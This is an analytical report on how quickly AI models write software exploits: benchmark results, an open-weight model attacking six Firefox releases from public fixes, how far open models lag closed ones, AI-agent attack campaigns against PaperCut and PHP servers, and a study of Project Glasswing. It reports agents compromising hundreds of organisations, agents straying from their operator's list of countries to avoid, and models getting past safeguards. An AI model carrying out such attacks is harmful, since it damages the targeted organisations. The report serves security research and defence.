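Models have improved more at moving through a network after a break-in. *The Last Ones*, a simulated company network, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the most capable US models completed an average of 28.5 of the steps, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten UK AISI's most difficult simulated network, according to Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

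*The Last Ones* has no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also starts with the attacker already inside the network, so it does not cover finding targets or delivering the exploit. The speed of those two steps may depend as much on what the attacker wants as on technical skill.

### Later tests by other organisations

Anthropic sells the models it tested, and the study's findings support its case for restricting Mythos Preview, so checks by other organisations are valuable. The closest comparison is ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley developed at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. As in the Firefox test, the model receives the vulnerable program and the patch. The research group Epoch AI notes that the programs have their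 usual protections switched on.

ExploitBench divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). An automatic grader, not a human or a language model, checks each one. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution for 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of six attempts. No other model achieved it for any flaw with the standard set-up. Anthropic ran these trials itself, but Cheng and colleagues checked the results and the records of each attempt.

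CAISI then ran the benchmark independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the share of the 16 capabilities that each model achieved across all the flaws:

| Model | Score on ExploitBench | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI |

The models differ more than these scores suggest. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% by earning points for the earlier stages, but it did not reach full code execution for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models in that test reached full code execution for 20 of the flaws on average. Anthropic reported a similar number, 21, for Mythos Preview, so two government institutes have confirmed that leading models can write complete exploits for about half of the set.

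Epoch AI similarly concluded from the public evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit writing (Ho, 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*).

These tests are better evidence that models can write exploits than of how quickly they can do it. ExploitBench limits a model's steps rather than its time, and it doesn't cover Firefox or Windows. ExploitGym gives models two hours, and Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) in that time. However, the models started with a proof of concept and a description of each flaw, and some of the usual protections were off.

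ExploitBench has since become too easy for newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 100%. Gooding (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that this score is not directly comparable with CAISI's because it pools five attempts at each flaw. In one of the successes, Astra recalled a different known flaw instead of working out the assigned one.

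Memorisation is a problem for tests built on old flaws, since a model may have read about them in training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra achieved full code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them as part of an exploit, so not every success came purely from turning a patch into an exploit.

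Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or outperforms Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests. The June results therefore no longer show what the best models can do, and the figures for the same 39 patches would probably be higher now.

### Who can use a model like this

Xiao and colleagues ran the public models with their safeguards off, and CAISI turned off the outer layer of safeguards on the US models it tested. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could get from it. Anthropic now offers one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI also restricts its model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Astra's published scores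 do not apply to the default version.

Safeguards of this kind can fail. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker who keeps trying may still get through, though each attempt risks drawing the company's attention.

The restrictions matter less if attackers can download a model that is nearly as good. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, never refused to work on exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks. AISI judged it about as capable on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, which had produced a single exploit in the Firefox test. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

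## Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai thought the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls. Anyone can now download the weights. In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox using security fixes that Mozilla had added to its public code but not yet shipped. Ament, Edelman and Barry report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that the model compromised all six Firefox versions they tried, for about $1,000 each.

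Attackers therefore no longer need a restricted model to build an exploit during the patch gap. It is less clear how much the published fixes helped, because the attacks on the latest versions also relied on an undisclosed flaw.

### What the test adds

For each version of Firefox, GLM-5.3 received only what was public on the day that version was released. The model had up to 48 hours to work offline without human help. It succeeded if opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. In a real attack, that could expose saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in.

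The six versions ranged from 156.0 to 158.0.1, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full study. They include every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours.

Anthropic had given its models the patches, whereas GLM-5.3 had to find the security fixes among Mozilla's other code changes, so only Epoch's times include this search. Mozilla makes the search harder by describing the fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements. GLM-5.3's success supports Barth and colleagues' finding that the other changes do little to hide the fixes.

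GLM-5.3 also had to attack the whole browser, whereas Anthropic's test targeted only the JavaScript engine. This makes the new result closer to a usable attack, but reading files is less than full control of the machine, and a real attacker would have to get victims to visit the page.

The third difference is who can use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It is too large for an ordinary laptop, but attackers can rent suitable machines or pay a company that hosts it. Ament and colleagues used hosting companies, including Z.ai, and met no refusals or other safeguards. Even if one company had blocked them, it could not have stopped somebody from running a separate copy.

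### How the exploit fits into the patch gap

The six versions were current for 40 days in total, an average of just under seven days each. An attacker who started on the day of a release and finished in 12 hours would have about six days left on average before the next version came out, and one who needed the full 48 hours would have nearly five. Both could have longer if the next version did not yet contain the fix, or if users were slow to install it.

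Attackers can have much more time with other software. Phone operating systems and router firmware also have patch gaps (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and KIberblick notes that their updates often take weeks or months. When a fix is public for that long before its release, it makes little difference whether developing the exploit takes 12 hours or 48.

These attacks would also be easy to misread in the published time-to-exploit series. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploit it before its patch is available, even if they learned of it from the fix. The flaw would enter the yearly average with a negative time to exploit, just like one that attackers had discovered themselves. Google's researchers saw no flood of new zero-days and took this as a sign that attackers were building exploits for flaws already public. If attackers start using fixes that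 haven't shipped, zero-days could also rise because attackers are reading patches. Investigators could tell these zero-days from independently discovered ones only by recording when each fix entered the public code.

### The second, unpublished flaw

Ament and colleagues report that all attacks on "the most recent Firefox versions" combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one. GLM-5.3 used the first to gain limited control over the browser and needed the second to reach the user's files. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

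Accounts differ on how many of the six versions required this second flaw. KIberblick reports that only the newest ones did, while *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that the model rediscovered the flaw in every case. Ament and colleagues' wording is consistent with both accounts. If the Russian account is right, published fixes alone were not enough for any of the six versions.

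For the latest versions, the test measures the patch gap combined with the discovery of a new flaw. Neither would have been enough alone, so the success rate is weak evidence of how much a fix by itself helps an attacker. If Mozilla had kept its fixes private, GLM-5.3 would have had to find the first flaw without the hint they gave. It might have managed that, since it found the second one unaided.

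Several of the six successes, and perhaps all, depended on the unpublished flaw, and neighbouring versions such as 157.0 and 157.0.1 share most of their code, so the results are not independent. If Mozilla had fixed the flaw in August, several of the successes might have become failures. Even if the six were independent, they would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 54% to 100%.

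According to KIberblick, the model found the flaw again in every attempt on these versions. Either an attacker or Mozilla could probably have found it just as reliably with GLM-5.3. Before each release, developers could usefully look for flaws that a freely available model finds every time.

Firefox 159.0 would be a useful next target because it no longer contains the unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues expect the flaw's removal to make future attacks from the patch gap harder, but they have not shown whether GLM-5.3 can still succeed. A more complete test would run the model on the same versions with and without the published fixes. If it compromised six versions with the fixes and one without, the fixes would explain most of its success, but if it compromised five without them, the experiment would mainly measure its ability to find flaws itself.

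Neither design would fully measure AI uplift, because that also requires a comparison with people working without the model. Epoch AI's test shows that an exploit can be ready within two days, but it does not show how much longer a skilled team without the model would have needed for the same six versions.

### What the attacks cost

The $1,000 is the marginal cost of attacking one more version once the preparation is complete. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment. Spread over six versions, that comes to at least $17,000 each. If the same preparation lasted for a year of weekly releases, the average cost per version would fall to about $2,800.

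Both figures include only what Epoch AI paid to use the model, not salaries. An attacker might spend less on preparation, because Epoch AI spent part of its money making the experiment realistic, or might waste more for lack of expertise. The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The marginal cost is consistent with that, but the research budget is too high.

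A newcomer has to pay for the preparation before its first attack, while a group that already has a working set-up can attack each new release for about $1,000. The group could also share or sell its set-up, which would have a similar effect to the script that automated the phf attack in 1996.

Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome, without comparable success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand a stronger model or a better attempt. Epoch AI's Firefox work cost more than $100,000 before further attacks became cheap, so the Chrome work may have stopped too early. Still, the failure shows that the cost of attacking Firefox does not apply to browsers in general.

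It also fits Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploits in ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. But open models are improving quickly. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How far open models are behind

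The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks. It finds the closed model whose results an open model matches, then counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

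The lower end comes from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June, matched two closed models from February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on these tasks. The upper end comes from simulated company networks, where a model must complete a long series of steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

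Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into a single score, the Cyber ECI. Barry uses it to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, which falls between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

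Epoch AI and AISI count the lag differently, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not necessarily mean that the lag has grown since July. Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months run from the spring to mid-October, when it published the comparison. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights about a month and a half earlier. By AISI's method, which counts from release to release, the lag is roughly five months. A lag counted to the present grows each day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly.

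Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) says that attackers had access to similarly capable models five months after Mythos Preview. This timing is consistent with Epoch AI's data, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Mythos Preview's higher Cyber ECI score suggests that "similarly" is a slight overstatement.

Other estimates of the lag cover general ability rather than cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at an average of four months in May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months in September, using data on the length of tasks models can complete. The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which calculated lags of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

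| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | General | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months, or about 5 from release to release |
| Raschka | December | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened the cybersecurity lag too. The October estimate was made before its weights were released, and Ament and colleagues cite early test results suggesting that it is stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. But a model can be closer to the frontier in general ability than in cybersecurity, so the 93-day figure can't replace testing it on exploits.

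### How long defenders keep a head start

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can do the same work with an open one. In that time, defenders must find flaws, release fixes and get them installed. Suppose they take 60 days to find a flaw, 30 to write and release the fix, and 40 to get it installed, for a total of 130 days. If the lag is 150 days, they finish 20 days before an open model catches up, but if it is 93 days, they finish 37 days after.

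Some closed models are available to defenders only through restricted programmes, so many organisations get a shorter head start or none. The head start also depends on attackers being unable to use the closed models themselves, and safeguards sometimes fail.

In July, AISI cautioned that the past lag did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched GPT-5.5 about four months after that model's jump, so the lag held in at least one case. By October the best closed models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI reported Astra's results in September, so if open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match Astra between January and April 2027.

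An attacker who waits for an open-weight model that can carry out the attack may also pay less, and so could try more often on the same budget. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, about 60% less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so real costs may differ.

A head start helps most with flaws that have been in the software for years, since defenders can remove them before attackers get a comparable model. It helps less with the patch gap, because a fix that Mozilla publishes in November gives attackers a clue right away, even if Mozilla has had a better model since April. Defenders also publish more of these clues as they find and fix more flaws. So however long their lead in models lasts, they still need to release fixes faster or keep them private until release.

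Open models are further behind in carrying out whole attacks. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better. In most of the scenarios, an attacker using GLM-5.3 would still have had to do some of the work.

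## Recorded attacks: PaperCut, PHP and the evidence that AI was used

At least one attacker has used AI agents to write exploits within hours and then used those exploits against real organisations. On 31 August 2026, somebody set agents to work on two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, and broke into the first victim's server in under four hours. The flaws had already been public for four days, so the agents' work accounts for only about 4% of the time from disclosure to attack. In October, somebody tried to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP four days before their disclosure, but nobody has shown that this attacker used AI.

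### The PaperCut campaign, stage by stage

PaperCut published its advisory on 27 August. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July and timed most of the later events to the second. It says the operator was probably a Russian speaker and ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

| Stage | Length | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
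| Advisory to empty workspace | About 4 days | Unknown |
| Workspace to comparison of the patched and unpatched versions | 70 minutes | Agents |
| Comparison to first break-in | 2 hours 45 minutes | Agents, with at least one request for a person's permission |
| First break-in to launch of the full campaign | 13 hours 50 minutes | Agents for part of it; the rest is unknown |
| Launch to last recorded break-in | 31 hours | Hundreds of agents, with some instructions from a person |

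The first break-in, in Australia, came 3 hours and 55 minutes after the operator created the workspace. The attacker first got the exploit working in a private test network, built about 1 hour and 50 minutes after the start, so the exploit took the agents somewhere between two and four hours. That is slower than Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit, but that time includes testing and an attack on a real target, which Anthropic's experiment did not.

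The agents looked for targets while they developed the exploit, rather than afterwards as is often assumed, so finding targets added hardly any time to the total. They had a first list of possible victims after 34 minutes, before they had compared the two versions of PaperCut, and more than 1,000 candidate addresses by the time they built the test network.

A person was still involved. About 80 minutes in, the software paused for the operator's permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an investigation by a second security firm, describes notes that the agents kept between sessions. One mentions material "requested by user", and another records that the user had interrupted a long scan. The notes do not show how many instructions the operator gave, or whether the operator wrote any of the code.

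The longest pause after the work began also suggests that the agents were waiting for a person. GreyNoise's timeline lists no events between 21:00 UTC on 31 August and 07:00 the next morning, which is midnight to 10 a.m. in Moscow. The operator may have been asleep, but the operator's location is unknown and the timeline includes only selected events. The ten-hour gap is more than twice as long as the time from empty workspace to first victim.

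### What filled the first four days

Neither firm explains why the work started on 31 August and not on 27 August. The operator may not have noticed the advisory. The four days also included a weekend, and the operator had other work, having used the same server since July to attack products from at least five other vendors. The operator may also have been waiting for somebody else to publish an exploit. The agents searched for public exploit code as soon as they had a workspace, which fits that explanation but is also a sensible first step in any case.

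Work could have begun earlier on a machine that nobody has found. Blackpoint Cyber recovered an archive of an earlier PaperCut project from the same server, so the workspace may not have been completely empty. However, the earliest activity the company recovered also dates from 31 August, so the earlier project may have been only a few hours older.

The reason for the delay in starting matters because the delay was much longer than the work itself. A model twice as fast would have brought the first break-in forward by about two hours, while starting on the day of the advisory would have brought it forward by about four days. If inattention caused the delay, closer monitoring of new advisories would greatly shorten this operator's time from disclosure to attack, and better exploit writing would barely change it.

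Four days is also not unusually fast. Attackers moved about as fast with the BeyondTrust flaw, and no link to AI has been established in that case. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that groups linked to China tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. The PaperCut flaws would look like an ordinary pair of n-days in a yearly average of time to exploit.

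It is harder to estimate how long the operator would have taken without AI. A skilled person might have compared the two versions and written an exploit in a day, while a less skilled one might have given up. PaperCut is a web application, so it was probably an easier target than a browser or kernel. The agents saved about 20 hours if the alternative was a day of expert work, or nearly two weeks if the work would otherwise have taken two weeks.

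### What the campaign achieved

The scale of the campaign was more unusual than its timing. After the launch on 1 September, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities.

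AI does not explain all of that speed, because an ordinary script can attack hundreds of machines at once. Scripts already did something similar with the phf flaw in 1996. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort of research, debugging and retrying, and that the attack techniques were familiar. The files it recovered list 291 failed targets from 1 September, sorted by cause so that the next attempt could deal with each problem separately. Sorting failures this way is tedious for a person, and a small group might not have done it without AI.

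The attackers harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and took more sensitive system or network secrets from 147. They gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified, which took them between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise notes that the attackers had not followed up on every break-in, so the 3% partly reflects a lack of attempts. It is not clear whether they meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

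The operator did not fully control the agents. They had a list, carried over from earlier campaigns, of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. But 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries, nine of them in South Africa. GreyNoise does not know why the agents deviated from the list.

### PHP2Shell, where attempts came before the fix

PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose server language is known, so a flaw that lets a stranger take over a PHP server is very valuable. In August 2026, researchers found two such flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that AI-assisted researchers had working exploits in two weeks.

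In this case, the documented use of AI was by defenders. People then spent about two months writing the fixes and coordinating their release, scheduled for 14:00 GMT on 21 October. The day before, a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News leaked some of the details.

| Event | Date (2026, UTC) | Time from publication of the CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on an Amazon decoy | 17 October | 4 days before |
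| First suspicious request to OffSeq's decoys | 20 October, 21:57 | 16 hours before |
| Several exploits used on Amazon's decoys | 21 October, from about 02:00 | 12 hours before |
| First CVE record published, around the release of the patches | 21 October, 13:48 | 0 |
| CISA lists both flaws as exploited | 26 October | 5 days after |
| First success against a GreyNoise decoy | 28 October, 05:14 | 6.6 days after |

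The attempts on 20 and 21 October may have come from people who had read the leak, but the attempt on 17 October came three days before it. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon does not know how the attacker got the information. Somebody in the group preparing the fix could have passed it on. It is also plausible that the attacker found the flaws independently, since two firms had found them separately within the same month. Amazon's researchers think the attempt was malicious because it came through a commercial anonymising network. That is reasonable but not conclusive, as a researcher testing an exploit might use the same kind of service.

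None of the early attempts is known to have worked. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) says that its decoys only imitate vulnerable servers, so nobody could have broken into them. Poireault does not say whether the exploits Amazon recorded would have worked against real systems.

For several days after the patch, the number of exploitation attempts overstated the danger. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure and millions by the next day. But dozens of experts told Greig that none had succeeded (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, 2026). The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then retracted the report. An exploit developer at VulnCheck described many of the public proofs of concept as "garbage and nonfunctional", because they worked only on test machines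 without the usual protections. VulnCheck had built a technique that overcame the main protection, but said this was far from trivial.

The first confirmed successes came a week after the patch. By 28 October, the decoys in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts and two successes, both from one address. Many of those attempts would have hit decoys that were not vulnerable, so the figures do not give a success rate, but they do show that attempt counts are a poor measure of break-ins. On the same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and that the attacks had led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Mass attacks had still not followed when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

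The time to exploit for PHP2Shell is about −4 days if failed attempts count as exploitation, as they do in GCVE's format. It is 5 days if the analyst uses CISA's listing and 6.6 days if the analyst uses the successful attack that GreyNoise recorded, although that attack was on a decoy. The flaws are zero-days by the first measure and n-days by the other two. A study of AI uplift could find a difference of ten days where none exists if it counted attempts for one group of flaws and successes for another.

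According to the PHP record, AI helped find a flaw, and researchers used AI to reach a working exploit. People handled the two months of coordination, and a person leaked the details. The record does not show who or what wrote the attackers' exploits, or how long they took to write.

### How good the evidence of AI use is

Investigators can support a claim that attackers used AI with three kinds of evidence, which differ a great deal in strength.

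| Evidence | What it can establish | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, notes or memory left by the agents | That AI was used, for which tasks, and often when | PaperCut; the ARTEX campaigns |
| Features of the code | That AI probably wrote some of it | Comments or structure typical of a language model |
| Speed alone | Nothing specific to AI | PHP2Shell |

The PaperCut case has the strongest kind of evidence that AI was used. The notes that Blackpoint Cyber recovered are written from the point of view of an assistant working for a user, and the same server held software for managing AI agents. The notes could be wrong about what the agents achieved, but other evidence supports them. Blackpoint Cyber found the server while investigating an attack it had contained, and GreyNoise worked with incident response firms to notify victims.

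Amazon has similar evidence from other attacks. According to Moses, Amazon's decoys captured requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026 from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework. The requests contained the agents' working memory from attack campaigns. In November 2026, Google also reported an exposed server that turned patches into exploits, which is especially relevant to n-days because the process started from a patch.

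Features of the code are weaker evidence. A language model may leave long explanatory comments or invented details, but an attacker can delete them, and a person can reuse code that a model wrote for somebody else. Even when investigators correctly infer that AI wrote an exploit, the finished code does not show how long it took to write. One tool that OffSeq saw in the PHP attacks included its name in its requests, which helps investigators link attempts made with that tool but does not show whether AI wrote it.

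Google also reported in May 2026 that attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. This is important evidence of what attackers can do, but it does not measure the time from disclosure to exploitation, because the attackers had no patch or advisory to start from.

Speed alone should not count as evidence of AI, because an early attacker may have obtained leaked details, bought the exploit or found the flaw first. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reports that the ransomware group Interlock began exploiting a flaw in Cisco's firewall management software 36 days before the flaw was disclosed in March 2026. That is nine times as early as the first PHP attempt. Bilge and Dumitras found even longer head starts years before language models could write exploits.

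A lack of evidence that attackers used AI is equally hard to interpret. If an attacker runs a model on a private machine and deletes the logs, investigators can examine only the attack itself. The published record of the PHP attacks would look the same whether or not some of the attackers used AI.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly but were not novel. This is consistent with the PaperCut case and with Blackpoint Cyber's view that AI saved effort on familiar techniques. The NCSC's finding covers the number and kind of attacks but not the time from disclosure to the first one, which could stay the same even if attackers hit three times as many victims per flaw.

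### Why notable incidents cannot give an average

The "under four hours" figure for PaperCut and Mandiant's older averages of several weeks measure different intervals, so comparing them doesn't show that AI has made attackers a hundred times faster. The four hours are counted from when the operator began work, and nobody knows when the attackers in Mandiant's older samples began theirs. By Mandiant's method, the time to exploit for PaperCut is about four days.

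The other problem is selection bias. Suppose 100 groups use AI agents to attack newly patched flaws. Five break in within a day, 25 take between a day and a month, and 70 never succeed. If security companies and journalists write only about the first five, readers will see an average of less than a day and a success rate of 100%. The actual success rate is 30%, and the median time for the groups that succeeded is more than a day. There is no median time for all 100 groups, because most never broke in.

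Failed campaigns sometimes become public. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a full session log in which an agent looked for targets and launched exploits after a single prompt from a person. When the agent found few exploitable machines for one product, it searched for flaws in more widely used software. Ordinary good configuration stopped the attack. Without the log, this campaign would probably have left no public trace, because organisations don't write incident reports about failed break-ins.

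The well-documented cases are also unusual because investigators know most about attackers who made mistakes. The PaperCut operator, for example, left a directory of working files open to the internet. Those files don't show whether more careful attackers would be faster because they are more skilled, or slower because they take time to hide.

The PaperCut case shows that an attacker using agents can get from an advisory to a real break-in within four hours of starting work, so defenders cannot safely assume that it takes longer. One case does not show how often this happens, and detailed agent logs are public for very few campaigns.

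To estimate an average, investigators would have to choose cases before knowing how fast the attacks were. They could take every flaw that CISA adds to its catalog in a given quarter and record when the earliest known attacker started work, when that attacker first broke in, and what kind of evidence pointed to AI. For most flaws, the start date and the evidence of AI would be blank. Publishing the incomplete records would at least show how small a share of attacks the vivid cases represent.

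## Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Recorded attacks can show that AI was involved, but not what would have happened without it. A natural experiment, in which outside events give one group something that a comparable group lacks, can help answer that question. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, published in November, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London compares these companies with firms outside the programme.

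The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The study is mostly about what AI did for defenders, and it has far too few cases to tell whether attackers became faster.

### How the comparison works

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), names 12 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and Mosk treats these 13 as the Glasswing group. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so its effects could have begun in March.

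Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in disclosures at the 13 firms after April with the change at firms without the model. Looking only at the 13 firms before and after April would attribute to the model the effects of everything else that changed that spring. Suppose a firm with the model goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a firm without it goes from 10 to 15. Disclosures tripled at the first firm and grew by half at the second, so the estimated effect of the model is 3 divided by 1.5, a doubling.

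Mosk fits this equation to monthly data from October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect controls for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect controls for whatever affected every firm at once. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to N keeps months without disclosures in the data, since zero has no logarithm. With Chinese firms as the comparison group, β is 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120%.

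The estimate is right only if both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk's checks support it. The groups did not diverge significantly in the months before access, and the estimated effect is about zero when the analysis is rerun as if Glasswing had launched one year earlier.

### Two imperfect comparison groups

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of them could ever join Glasswing. But they are much smaller, averaging 0.6 disclosures a month before the launch, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm.

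Chinese vendors also work under different rules. China requires companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery, according to the Atlantic Council. This rule would not bias the comparison unless it changed, for example by becoming stricter after April. Mosk found no sign that it had become stricter, since Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws per month after the launch, up from 46. However, public data would not include flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

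Another weakness is that Chinese firms lacked Anthropic's ordinary models too. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and when Mosk adjusts for growth since then, the increase linked to Mythos Preview drops from about 120% to 63%. That adjustment probably removes too much, because it also takes out the growth in March, when partners were already using Mythos Preview.

The second group is 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have gained access on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mosk therefore ends this comparison in May, which leaves only two months after the launch. The estimated increase in disclosures is about 40%, but this estimate is less certain.

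Some of the 26 may already have had the model during those two months, because Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 unnamed organisations in April. Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 a month to 67 in April and May. If Oracle or others already had the model, the comparison understates its effect.

Firms in both groups could use other AI tools, so the study estimates what Mythos Preview added to the tools already available rather than the effect of AI as a whole.

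### More disclosures, and a shorter wait before publication

The average Glasswing firm went from 29 disclosures a month to 116. This fourfold rise is larger than Mosk's main estimate, partly because Microsoft and Google published about two thirds of the group's flaws after the launch and the main estimate gives every firm equal weight. Using another method that gives more weight to firms with many disclosures, Mosk finds that Glasswing firms' disclosures roughly tripled relative to those of Chinese firms.

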